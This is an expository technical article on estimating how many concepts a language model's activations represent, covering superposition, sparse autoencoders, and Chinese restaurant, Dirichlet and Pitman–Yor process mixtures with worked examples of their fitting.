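# Counting concepts in neural network activations with Dirichlet process clustering

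## What it means to count the concepts in a network

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Researchers have found that these lists represent properties a person can name, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a famous bridge. Counting the concepts in a network means estimating how many such properties the lists represent. There is no accepted way to do this. Common methods are fairly good at finding concepts, but the researcher has to decide beforehand how many to find.

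A language model processing the sentence "The players walked onto the court" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts them based on the words that came before. The list for one token after a given layer is that token's activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the activation vector for "court" after layer 12 has 2,304 numbers. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) takes its data from this layer. The word "court" would get a different vector in a sentence about a trial. Each vector represents a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, called the activation space, or an arrow from the origin to that point.

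A concept is a property of the input that a person can name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that a concept may be present or absent in any given text, and their examples range from economic inequality to people called Katie or Kathryn. A feature is a direction in activation space that some method has learned from data and that is meant to represent one concept. Researchers also use "feature" for the directions they suppose the network itself uses, so McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, call the learned directions "latents". Researchers choose how many latents to learn without knowing how many directions the network itself uses.

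A neuron is one position in the vector, so the Gemma layer has 2,304 neurons. Counting them does not give the number of concepts, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A rotation alone can cause this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that lie along the axes of two neurons. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, although the directions remain perpendicular and rotating them back recovers everything.

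Polysemantic neurons can also come from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first is active, with strength 1, reading the vector along its direction gives 1, and reading it along either of the others gives −½. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers the correct strength of all three features from two dimensions. But if all three are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, which is the same result as when none is active. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

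*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that a layer with width of order k² log m can store m features so that a weighted sum reads each one back to a fixed accuracy, as long as at most k are active on any input, and that no scheme can do much better. For a fixed k, the number of features that fit therefore grows exponentially with the width. The theorem concerns what could fit, and a trained network may hold far fewer features, but it does mean that the width of 2,304 gives very little indication of the count.

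### Methods that start from a number

The simplest way to look for groups among activation vectors is k-means. The researcher picks a number K and places K centres in activation space. The algorithm assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the centres stop moving. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaled-up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, ran k-means on BERT, an early language model with 768 numbers per word at each layer, and set K to 600. They based this choice on earlier work, in which 600 to 1,000 clusters had seemed a fair balance between too many groups and too few. The researchers in that earlier work had also tried the elbow and silhouette methods, two standard ways to score the clusters at each K, but got no consistent answer. The figure of 600 is not a count of concepts. In a copy of BERT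 that the team had trained to label parts of speech, about 68 per cent of the last layer's k-means clusters matched a single tag, meaning that at least 95 per cent of their words had that tag. There were only 48 tags, so many clusters must have matched the same one.

A Gaussian mixture replaces the centres with clouds. The model supposes that the data come from K components, each a bell-shaped distribution N with its own mean μₖ, its own covariance Cₖ (which sets how far the cloud spreads in each direction) and a weight πₖ for how common it is:

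p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ), with k running from 1 to K.

For any vector x, the share πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / p(x) is the probability that component k produced it. Under the model, exactly one component produced each vector, so the shares measure uncertainty about which one, not membership of several groups at once. A cluster is a component with at least one observed vector assigned to it. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted simplified mixtures, with only ten main directions of spread per component, to 100 million activation vectors from each layer they studied in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set K at about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000, and used k-means to choose the starting means.

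Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) drop the idea of groups. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few features out of a large learned dictionary. In the basic version, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the rebuilt vector is

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with i running from 1 to F.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a constant vector, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of the feature on this input, which the SAE computes as a weighted sum of the numbers in x with negative results set to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, and the penalty pushes most strengths to zero. The researcher chooses F, the dictionary width, before training. Templeton and colleagues chose roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. In all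 three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Many features in the largest dictionary never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens. The number that did fire also rose with the width, to about 12 million in the largest dictionary, so it doesn't give the true count either.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses dictionaries with widths from 16,384 to 524,288 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The widest is 32 times as wide as the narrowest, although both are for the same vectors.

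### Why anyone wants the number

The most obvious use for a count is to check how complete a dictionary of features is. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, then looked for a feature for each one. Even the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. The team had no estimate of how many features existed and no way of telling when they had found them all. They thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude, and wondered whether getting all of them was "even the right frame". Completeness matters for safety work because someone who searches a dictionary for a feature connected with deception and finds none has learned little unless the dictionary is close to complete.

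A count would also help in choosing a dictionary width, because without one it is hard to tell whether a wider dictionary has found more concepts or divided the same concepts more finely. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on the Qwen3 language models. They swapped the rebuilt vectors into the smallest model and measured how well it still predicted text. On the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the wider dictionary gave less stable results than the narrower one when the number of active features was the same. He and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which one broad feature splits into several narrow ones. That would fit the general tendency that *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes for one family of SAEs,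 where small widths capture coarse features that recur in many places and large widths capture more specific concepts.

Counting concepts would also let us compare layers and models, for example to see whether a late layer carries more concepts than an early one, or a large model more than a small one. The sizes of existing dictionaries cannot show this because researchers choose them in advance. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with the same two standard widths, 16,000 and 256,000, at every layer of every model. A comparison needs a count that is estimated from the data and can differ between layers and models.

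### One group each, or several concepts at once

Counting concepts first requires deciding what to count. *Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes* (Broderick, Jordan and Pitman, 2012) distinguishes two ways of sorting items. A partition puts each item in exactly one group. A feature allocation lets each item have several features at once, or none. In the paper's example, the items are pictures and the features are the animals that appear in them. k-means and Gaussian mixtures produce partitions. An SAE produces something close to a feature allocation, but it also gives a strength to each feature an item has.

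The two can give different counts for the same data. The table below covers four sentences and three concepts, and its last column groups sentences that have exactly the same concepts.

| Sentence | About tennis | In French | A question | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The final set went to a tie-break. | yes | no | no | A |
| 2. Qui a gagné le tournoi de tennis ? | yes | yes | yes | B |
| 3. When does the library close? | no | no | yes | C |
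| 4. Le train a du retard. | no | yes | no | D |

The feature allocation has three features: tennis covers sentences 1 and 2, French covers 2 and 4, and question covers 2 and 3. The partition has four groups. A hundred more sentences with the same four combinations would not change either count. Sentences with the missing combinations would raise the number of groups to eight, but there would still be three features. With 20 concepts that combine freely, there could be over a million groups.

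A partition can also have fewer clusters than there are concepts. If language shifts the activation vectors much more than topic or grammar does, a clustering method may well produce only two clusters, English and French, and miss tennis. So the number of clusters is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of concepts, and the size of the error depends on which concepts occur together and how strongly each one shifts the vectors.

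Statisticians have long known about this limitation. Griffiths and Ghahramani, in *Infinite Latent Feature Models and the Indian Buffet Process*, point out that giving each object a single class suits objects that fall into fairly uniform subsets, but that several features describe many other objects better. Activation vectors are the second kind of object under superposition, because each is a sum of many active features. There is still a case for clustering them. Shafran and colleagues start from earlier findings that activation vectors are spread unevenly through their space and tend to group by meaning, with only a few directions of variation within each group. If that is right, the groups are real, even if they don't correspond one-to-one with concepts.

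Counting features instead of groups is also difficult, because concepts can be combinations of other concepts. Templeton and colleagues note that a model could identify New York City with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. It is then unclear whether New York City counts as another concept. Giving it its own entry makes the dictionary longer, but one active feature can then represent it instead of two. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between the size of the dictionary and the number of features needed to describe an input, and gives some reason to think that one size is special. Under its assumptions, removing even one feature from the right dictionary, while still describing every input perfectly, means that some input needs twice as many features. Such a jump would give the count a definite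 meaning, but the result requires data that cover every combination of features, and real text probably doesn't come close.

### Leaving the number open

Bayesian statistics can group items without fixing the number of groups in advance. The Chinese restaurant process is a prior, meaning a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data, over partitions with no upper limit on the number of groups. Items arrive one at a time, and each either joins an existing group or starts a new one. Giving each group its own distribution over activation vectors, typically a Gaussian, produces a Dirichlet process mixture. Fitting this mixture to the vectors gives the researcher both the clusters and their number. *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014) explains that the Indian buffet process plays the same role for feature allocations, in which each item can have several features.

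A Dirichlet process mixture does not fix the number of clusters in advance, but it always returns some number. For that number to be a trustworthy count of concepts, it should stabilize as more text of the same kind is added, and it should not change much with settings unrelated to the network, such as the shape the model assumes for a cluster. It should also be roughly right on data whose concepts are already known. The last test is a particular concern because, as the table shows, a method can recover all four groups perfectly and still be wrong about the three concepts.

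## The Chinese restaurant process and how its number of clusters grows

Under the Chinese restaurant process, a new item joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size. The concentration parameter α controls how likely a new item is to start its own group. The number of groups grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of items. This growth is a property of the prior, before any activation vectors are taken into account.

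### The seating rule

The name comes from an image that Crane (2016), in *The Ubiquitous Ewens Sampling Formula*, credits to Lester Dubins and Jim Pitman. Customers enter a restaurant with an unlimited number of tables, and the first one sits anywhere. Once n customers have sat down, customer n + 1

- joins a table that already has nₖ customers with probability nₖ/(n + α), or
- opens a new table with probability α/(n + α).

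The customers are the items and the tables are the groups. Suppose α = 1 and four customers sit at two tables, three at one and one at the other. The fifth customer joins the larger table with probability 3/5, the smaller one with probability 1/5, and opens a new table with probability 1/5. Larger groups are more likely to gain members, so a group that is larger early on tends to stay larger. α can be any positive number, and a larger α makes new groups more likely.

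The seating rule sets only the prior probability of each grouping of activation vectors, which does not depend on where the vectors lie.

The formula for the probability of a new cluster predates the Chinese restaurant process. In *The sampling theory of selectively neutral alleles* (1972), the geneticist Warren Ewens studied samples of genes from a population where every mutation creates a variant that has never existed before. He found that after n genes, the next one is an unseen variant with probability α/(α + n), where α depends on the mutation rate and the population size.

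Multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps gives the probability of a whole partition. For n items in K groups of sizes n₁, …, n_K it is

P = α^K (n₁ − 1)! (n₂ − 1)! … (n_K − 1)! / [α(α + 1)(α + 2) … (α + n − 1)].

Each new group contributes one factor of α. A group that grows to size nₖ also contributes 1 × 2 × … × (nₖ − 1), because its second member joined a group of one, its third a group of two, and so on. The denominator is the product of the n + α terms from all the steps.

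Suppose five items are seated with α = 1, so that items 1, 2 and 3 form one group and items 4 and 5 are each alone. Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps gives 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/60. The formula gives the same value, 2! × 0! × 0! / (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5) = 2/120. There are ten ways to split five items into groups of 3, 1 and 1, so the chance of getting those group sizes is 1/6. The chance that all five items share one group is 1/5, and the chance that all five are alone is 1/120.

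*Non-parametric models*, by Goodman, O'Donnell and Tenenbaum, describes the process's preference for partitions with few groups as a simplicity bias. Whether this bias exists, and how strong it is, depends on α. Moving one item out of a group of size s into a group of its own multiplies the probability of the partition by α/(s − 1). With α = 1, this never raises the probability, and for a group of a million items it divides it by about a million. With α = 3,100, the same move raises the probability if the group has 3,100 items or fewer.

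### Why the order of the items does not matter

The probability of a partition depends on the sizes of the groups but not on the order in which the items arrived. Suppose items 1 and 2 end up alone, and items 3, 4 and 5 form the group of three. The steps now have probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the product is again 1/60. Statisticians call a distribution exchangeable if relabelling the items leaves every probability unchanged. A prior for activation vectors should be exchangeable, because a researcher could list the vectors in any order.

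The process is also consistent across sample sizes. If we group 100 million items and then keep a random million of them, the remaining groups have the same distribution as if we had grouped only a million. The expected numbers of groups at a million and at 100 million items therefore come from the same model, even though they differ.

Text doesn't quite satisfy the assumption of exchangeability. Vectors from neighbouring tokens tend to resemble each other because they come from the same sentence and document. Shuffling the vectors makes their order uninformative, but a million vectors from a hundred articles will still have less variety than a million from a hundred thousand articles. The formulas depend only on n, so they give the same result for both samples.

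Crane reports that if the groups are exchangeable and the chance that item n + 1 opens a new group depends only on n, then that chance must be α/(α + n) for some α. So the choice between this formula and other exchangeable priors depends on whether the number of groups found so far is irrelevant to the chance of finding another. For concepts, that seems doubtful. If the first million vectors fell into 10,000 groups, most people would expect more new groups in the next million than if they had fallen into ten. With α fixed, the expected number of new groups is the same in both cases.

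### The Dirichlet process and its weights

The seating rule describes a growing sample. The Dirichlet process gives another description of the same model, in which the groups have fixed but unknown shares of an infinite population and the items are independent draws from it.

*A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems* (Ferguson, 1973) introduced the Dirichlet process as a prior over unknown probability distributions of any shape. The process takes a number α and a base distribution H, and each draw from it is a probability distribution G. If we divide the space into any finite number of regions B₁, …, Bₘ, the probabilities that G gives to these regions follow a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution for lists of proportions that add up to 1, with parameters αH(B₁), …, αH(Bₘ). On average, G gives each region the same probability as H does, and a larger α keeps G closer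 to H.

Ferguson proved that, given n draws from G, G follows another Dirichlet process with one unit of weight added at each observed value. The next draw is therefore a fresh value from H with probability α/(α + n), and otherwise repeats an earlier value with probability proportional to how often it has occurred. This is the seating rule with a value attached to each table. Antoniak (1974) notes in *Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes with Applications to Bayesian Nonparametric Problems* that α enters the formula as if it were a "prior sample size", so setting α = 100 gives the base distribution as much weight as 100 observations.

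Draws from G repeat exactly, even when H is a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian, because G puts all its probability on separate points. Ferguson saw this as a drawback. If the process were the alternative in a test of whether some numbers are uniformly distributed, the test would only check whether any two of them were identical. The repeats make the process useful for clustering. Each repeated value is the mean and covariance of a component, and the vectors that share it scatter around the mean without coinciding. Antoniak extended Ferguson's theory to data of this kind, where we observe the draws only through random error.

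The value of α also determines how likely two items are to share a group. Antoniak shows that the first two draws are equal with probability 1/(α + 1), and by exchangeability the same holds for any two draws. Two randomly chosen activation vectors therefore have an even chance of sharing a group when α = 1, and about a one in 3,100 chance when α = 3,100.

Blackwell and MacQueen (1973), in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes*, started from an urn instead. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. Blackwell and MacQueen allowed a continuum of colours and proved that the proportions in the urn converge to a random limit, which is distributed as Ferguson's process. Given that limit, the draws are independent. A large group in the sample is therefore evidence that the group has a large share of the population, which is why large groups tend to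 attract more members even if the activation vectors don't influence one another.

Sethuraman (1994), in *A Constructive Definition of Dirichlet Priors*, showed how to generate these shares directly, with a procedure now called stick-breaking. Take a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction V₁. Then break a fraction V₂ off what remains, and continue for ever. The length of piece k is the weight of component k:

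πₖ = Vₖ (1 − V₁)(1 − V₂) … (1 − Vₖ₋₁).

The fractions are independent, and each follows a Beta(1, α) distribution, which has mean 1/(1 + α). The weights play the same role as the πₖ in an ordinary Gaussian mixture, except that there are infinitely many of them. Miller (2018), in *An elementary derivation of the Chinese restaurant process from Sethuraman's stick-breaking process*, proves directly that drawing a piece for each item with these weights as probabilities, and then keeping only which items share a piece, gives the seating rule.

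With α = 1, each break removes half of the remaining stick on average. After 20 breaks, the average remainder is 1/2²⁰, about a millionth of the original length, so the first 20 of the infinitely many pieces cover nearly the whole stick.

### Logarithmic growth

The expected number of groups follows from the seating rule in two steps, as Antoniak showed. Item i arrives when i − 1 items are already there, so it opens a new group with probability α/(α + i − 1), whatever the earlier items did. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of groups among n items:

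E[K] = α/α + α/(α + 1) + α/(α + 2) + … + α/(α + n − 1) ≈ α ln(1 + n/α).

The approximation replaces the sum with the area under the curve α/(α + x) from 0 to n. This underestimates the sum, but always by less than one group.

With α = 1, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 14 for a million vectors and 19 for 100 million, so a hundred times as much data adds fewer than five groups. Once n is much larger than α, each doubling of the data adds about α ln 2 ≈ 0.69α groups.

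Stick-breaking helps explain why the number of clusters grows logarithmically. Each break lowers the log of the remaining stick's length by 1/α on average, so it takes about α ln n breaks to reduce that length to 1/n. At that point, a sample of n items should contain only about one item from all the remaining components together. The component weights shrink roughly geometrically, so reaching each further component takes a sample larger by a constant factor.

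Antoniak observes that new values become increasingly rare, but their expected number still grows without limit. So under this prior the number of groups will not stabilize completely, although for a small α it may grow too slowly to notice.

Larger counts require a much larger α. Shafran and colleagues chose about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components. For a Dirichlet process mixture to have these prior means at 100 million vectors, α would have to be about 71, 670 and 3,100 respectively. With α = 3,100, doubling the data to 200 million vectors would increase the expected number of components by about 2,150.

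α determines the spread of the number of clusters as well as its mean. Whether one vector opens a new cluster is independent of whether another does, so the variance of the number of clusters is the sum of p(1 − p), where p is each vector's probability of opening one. With α = 3,100 and 100 million vectors, the mean is about 32,200 and the standard deviation about 170. The prior therefore puts roughly 95 per cent of its probability within 340 clusters of the mean, or about 1 per cent either way. A researcher who fixes α at 3,100 has come close to choosing the number of clusters in advance, which the method was meant to avoid. The vectors can still move the fitted number away from the prior mean, but they do so through the component distributions.

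The usual solution is to treat α as unknown and give it a prior. Antoniak proved that, if we could see the partition, the number of groups would contain all the information about α, and their sizes would add none. Fourteen groups among a million items would suggest an α of about 1, whether the groups were equal in size or one held nearly all the items. An estimate of α therefore doesn't independently support the number of clusters found in the same fit, because it depends largely on that number.

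### Power-law growth and the Pitman–Yor process

The Pitman–Yor process adds a second parameter, the discount d, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The other parameter, the strength θ, takes the place of α and must be greater than −d. If n items have formed K groups, the next item

- joins a group of size nₖ with probability (nₖ − d)/(n + θ), or
- opens a new group with probability (θ + dK)/(n + θ).

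When d = 0, this is the Chinese restaurant process with α = θ. When the discount d is positive, each existing group's weight falls by d, and the weight for starting a new group rises by the same amount. The chance of a new group therefore rises with the number of existing groups, K, so having found many groups is a reason to expect more.

The growth is easiest to derive when θ = 0. The chance of a new group after n items is then dK/n, so each new item multiplies the expected number of groups by 1 + d/n. Multiplying these factors together gives approximately

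E[K] ≈ n^d / Γ(1 + d),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For d = 0.5, Γ(1.5) is about 0.886. At 100 million vectors n^0.5 is 10,000, so the expected number of groups is about 11,300. Doubling the data multiplies the number by 2^0.5, an increase of 41 per cent, whereas under the Chinese restaurant process it adds a constant.

| Prior | 10,000 vectors | 1 million | 100 million |
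|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| α = 100 | 462 | 922 | 1,382 |
| α = 3,100 | 4,470 | 17,900 | 32,200 |
| d = 0.3, θ = 0 | 18 | 70 | 280 |
| d = 0.5, θ = 0 | 113 | 1,130 | 11,300 |
| d = 0.8, θ = 0 | 1,700 | 67,700 | 2.7 million |

For both α = 1 and d = 0.5 in the table, two randomly chosen vectors share a group with probability 1/2. But at 100 million vectors, the mean number of groups is 19 for α = 1 and 11,300 for d = 0.5. The common groups can look much the same under the two priors, and almost all of the difference in the count comes from rare groups.

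Pitman and Yor (1997), in *The Two-Parameter Poisson–Dirichlet Distribution Derived from a Stable Subordinator*, define the weights by stick-breaking, where the k-th break removes a fraction of the remaining stick drawn from a Beta(1 − d, θ + kd) distribution. (They write α for the discount d.) For d = 0.5 and θ = 0, the average fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After 20 breaks, an average of 1/21 of the stick remains, compared with about a millionth for a Dirichlet process with concentration α = 1. Pitman and Yor also show that the weight of the r-th largest component eventually falls off as r^(−1/d). For d = 0.5, the 1,000th largest component has about 1/100 of the weight of the 100th largest.

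The Pitman–Yor process also leaves the number of groups far more uncertain. Crane states a theorem by Pitman that the number of groups divided by n^d converges to a random number, which varies between draws from the prior. For d = 0.5 and θ = 0, the middle 90 per cent of the distribution runs from about 900 to 28,000 groups at 100 million vectors. So even with both parameters fixed, the data can influence the number of groups much more than they can with α fixed at 3,100.

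Crane also describes the case where the discount d is negative and θ is set to a whole number M times −d. There can then never be more than M groups, and each group found makes further ones less likely. In the two-parameter family, the number of groups is therefore bounded when the discount is negative, grows logarithmically when it is zero, and grows as a power law when it is positive.

A power law is the natural guess for words in a language. A few words are very common, and a very large number occur only once or twice even in a huge collection of text. The frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/r, a regularity called Zipf's law. Matching this to r^(−1/d) would put the discount d close to 1. The Chinese restaurant process with a small α would badly underestimate the rate at which new words keep appearing.

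The idea that concepts behave like words is a guess. If a layer represents each rare surname, village and technical term separately, its concepts should have a long tail like that of the words. But a concept such as "is about tennis" covers hundreds of words, and a network may never learn to represent things that occur only a few times in its training data. A network also has finitely many parameters, so a power law could hold only up to some point.

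A group may also be a combination of concepts. If twenty concepts combine freely and some combinations are much rarer than others, new groups will keep appearing for a long time. The number of clusters could then appear to follow a power law over a wide range of sample sizes, even though there are only twenty concepts. Power-law growth in the clusters would therefore be weak evidence for power-law growth in the concepts.

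### The chance of a concept not yet seen

The expression α/(n + α) seems to give the probability that, after n activation vectors, the next one belongs to a group that has not appeared before. This probability matters for completeness. With α = 1 and n = 100 million, it is one in 100 million. With α = 3,100 and the same n, it is about one in 32,000, so another million vectors would add about 31 new groups.

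The same reasoning applies to groups that a sample has missed. According to Crane, Ewens estimated the number of variants in a population that are absent from a sample as α times the logarithm of the ratio of population size to sample size. Suppose we sample 100 million vectors from a body of text with a trillion tokens. The ratio is 10,000, and its logarithm is about 9.2. We would expect to have missed about nine groups with α = 1, and about 28,600 with α = 3,100, which is nearly as many as the sample contained.

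These figures come from the prior. For a given α, the chance of a new group is the same whether the first 100 million vectors fell into five groups or five million. The vectors affect it only through the estimate of α, which assumes logarithmic growth. Under the Pitman–Yor process with d = 0.5 and θ = 0, the chance is half the number of groups found so far, divided by n. With 11,300 groups at 100 million vectors, this gives about 56 new groups in the next million.

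If we could see the groups, we could check which formula fits better by counting the groups with a single member. By exchangeability, every item is as likely to be alone in its group as the last item, which is alone exactly when it has opened a new group. The expected number of single-member groups is therefore n times the chance that the last item opened one. For the Chinese restaurant process this is about α, however large the sample. For the Pitman–Yor process with d = 0.5 it is about half of all the groups, so it grows with the number of groups. Geneticists can make this comparison because they can observe the variant of each gene. We have to infer the groups of activation vectors, and whether a stray vector counts as its own group depends on the cluster shape that the model assumes.

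The prior also excludes the possibility that we have seen every group. Crane illustrates this with a sample in which all the items so far share one group. The probability that only one group exists is zero at the start, and no amount of data can raise it. The same is true of any other finite total, because under the prior the number of groups grows without limit. If a layer had 5,000 groups, a Dirichlet process mixture with a fixed α would still give a positive chance of a new one after every vector. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) explains that the fitted number of clusters need not converge to the true number in such cases. A very small α/(n + α) therefore means that new groups should be rare in text of the same kind, but it can't show that the list is complete.

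## Fitting the model to activation vectors

The seating rule gives each grouping of the vectors a prior probability, and the component distributions measure how well the grouping fits the vectors. Multiplying the two and rescaling so the results sum to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each grouping given the vectors. Ten vectors can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and the number grows so quickly that checking every grouping of a million vectors is impossible. Fitting methods therefore either draw groupings at random from the posterior or look for a single good one.

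### The Gaussian component and its prior

The mean μₖ and covariance Cₖ of each Gaussian component come from the base distribution H (also known as the base measure), which describes where clusters tend to lie and how widely they tend to spread. The standard choice is the normal-inverse-Wishart prior, which Chamroukhi, Bartcus and Glotin (2015), in *Dirichlet Process Parsimonious Mixtures for clustering*, write in two steps:

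Cₖ ~ inverse-Wishart(ν, Ψ)

μₖ ~ N(m, Cₖ/κ), given Cₖ.

The inverse-Wishart is a distribution over covariance matrices. Ψ sets the typical covariance, and ν sets how closely the clusters' covariances match it. The cluster means scatter around m, and a larger κ keeps them closer to it.

This prior is popular because it is conjugate: after we observe some vectors from a cluster, its mean and covariance still follow a normal-inverse-Wishart distribution, with new settings. For n vectors with average x̄ and scatter matrix S (the sum of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ over the vectors), the new settings are

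κ′ = κ + n, ν′ = ν + n, m′ = (κm + n x̄)/(κ + n),

Ψ′ = Ψ + S + [κn/(κ + n)] (x̄ − m)(x̄ − m)ᵀ.

The prior has the same effect on the estimated mean as κ extra vectors at m. In d dimensions, if ν > d + 1, it counts as ν − d − 1 extra vectors in the estimated covariance.

In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) applied this model to the final activation vectors of image networks. They point out that a very large ν gives all clusters the same covariance, while a small ν leaves each cluster's estimate nearly independent of the others. They knew the class of every training image, so they could set the typical covariance to the average spread within a class. This isn't possible when the clusters are unknown. Chaumeny and colleagues instead set Ψ to the covariance of the whole dataset, which also includes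 the distances between clusters.

To decide whether a vector x belongs in cluster k, we need the posterior predictive density:

p(x | cluster k) = ∫ N(x | μ, C) p(μ, C | vectors in cluster k) dμ dC.

The posterior predictive density of a cluster at x averages the Gaussian density at x over the cluster's possible means and covariances, weighted by their probability given its current members. With the normal-inverse-Wishart prior H, the result is a multivariate Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian because the covariance is uncertain. A new cluster has no members, so the average uses H alone and gives the prior predictive density p(x).

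### One sweep of Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling starts from any partition, such as one with all the vectors in a single cluster, and reconsiders one vector at a time. The prior is exchangeable, so we can treat whichever vector we are reconsidering as the last to arrive and apply the seating rule to it. One sweep goes as follows:

1. Remove a vector x from its cluster, and delete the cluster if it is now empty.
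2. For each remaining cluster, multiply its size by its fit: nₖ p(x | cluster k).
3. For a new cluster, multiply α by the prior fit: α p(x).
4. Divide these numbers by their total to turn them into probabilities.
5. Draw one of the options at random with these probabilities, and put x there.
6. Repeat for the next vector, until every vector has had a turn.

In a one-dimensional example of such a draw, every component has variance 1, the base distribution for the means is N(0, 9), and α = 1. Cluster A contains −0.4, 0 and 0.4, cluster B contains only 4, and the vector to place is 2.5.

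Since the variance is known, the predictive distribution is Gaussian. For a cluster of n numbers with average x̄, the posterior for the cluster's mean has variance v = 1/(1/9 + n), and the best estimate of the mean is v n x̄. The predictive distribution is N(v n x̄, v + 1). For B, the estimated mean is 3.6 rather than 4 because the base distribution pulls it towards 0.

| Option | Size or α | Predictive distribution | Density at 2.5 | Product | Probability |
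|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 3 | N(0, 1.32) | 0.033 | 0.098 | 0.24 |
| Cluster B | 1 | N(3.6, 1.90) | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.53 |
| New cluster | 1 | N(0, 10) | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.23 |

A is three times as large as B, but B fits the new point more than six times as well, so B is the most likely choice. With α = 10, the probability of a new cluster would rise from 0.23 to 0.75.

The base distribution also affects the number of clusters. A researcher who knows little about where the clusters lie might widen it from N(0, 9) to N(0, 900). This spreads the prior fit over a much larger range, which lowers the density at 2.5 and reduces the probability of a new cluster to 0.05.

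If α has its own prior, the sampler also draws a new α after each sweep. After enough sweeps, the sampler visits each partition roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Chaumeny and colleagues ran four chains of 2,000 iterations, dropped the first 100 of each and kept every second partition after that, which left 3,800 partitions. For non-conjugate priors, the predictive density usually has no simple formula, and Neal (1998) proposed two kinds of sampler for that case.

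### Splitting and merging whole clusters

Moving one vector at a time makes it hard to split a cluster. Suppose 1,000 vectors from two neighbouring groups share one cluster. The first vector to leave must start a new cluster, which has prior weight α against 999 for the old one. The next vector can join the new cluster with weight 1, against 998 for the old one. Most new clusters disappear before they grow. *A Split-Merge Markov Chain Monte Carlo Procedure* (Jain and Neal, 2000) proposed moves that split or merge whole clusters at once, and found that they work better than Gibbs sampling when components are similar.

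The sampler accepts or rejects a split by comparing the two partitions. By the formula for the probability of a partition, splitting a cluster of n vectors into parts of a and b multiplies the prior probability by

α (a − 1)! (b − 1)! / (n − 1)!.

With α = 1, splitting a cluster of 1,000 vectors into two halves multiplies the prior probability by about 10⁻³⁰². To offset this, the split has to roughly double the density at each vector on (geometric) average. Raising α to 3,100 only changes the factor to about 10⁻²⁹⁸, so α has little influence on whether a large cluster splits. Dinari, Zamir and colleagues (2022), in *CPU- and GPU-based Distributed Sampling in Dirichlet Process Mixtures for Large-scale Analysis*, likewise note that with many data points, the data and the prior on the components usually influence the number of clusters more than α does. In 2,304 dimensions, an improvement of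 0.03 per cent per dimension is enough to double the density, which is one reason to treat counts in high dimensions with caution.

Dinari and colleagues built on Chang's sampler from *Parallel Sampling of DP Mixture Models using Sub-Clusters Splits*. The sampler maintains two provisional subclusters within each cluster and repeatedly refits them. It proposes splitting the cluster into these two, so its proposals are usually sensible. Between proposals, it draws explicit weights, means and covariances for the existing clusters. Once these are fixed, each vector can be assigned to a cluster independently of the others, so a graphics processor can assign many vectors at the same time.

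### Variational inference and its cap

Sampling can still be very slow. *Variational Inference for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (Blei and Jordan, 2006) replaces it with optimisation. Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, adjusted to be as close to the posterior as possible. The usual version allows at most T components. In stick-breaking, component T takes the rest of the stick, so later components have no weight.

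Each vector i has a share rᵢₖ in each component k, and its shares add up to 1. The algorithm alternates between two updates:

- It sets rᵢₖ in proportion to exp(E[log πₖ] + E[log N(xᵢ | μₖ, Cₖ)]), where E is the average under the current approximation.
- It adds up the shares to get an effective size Nₖ for each component, then updates the component's mean and covariance with the conjugate formulas, weighting each vector by its share. The fraction Vₖ of the remaining stick gets the distribution Beta(1 + Nₖ, α + Nₖ₊₁ + … + N_T).

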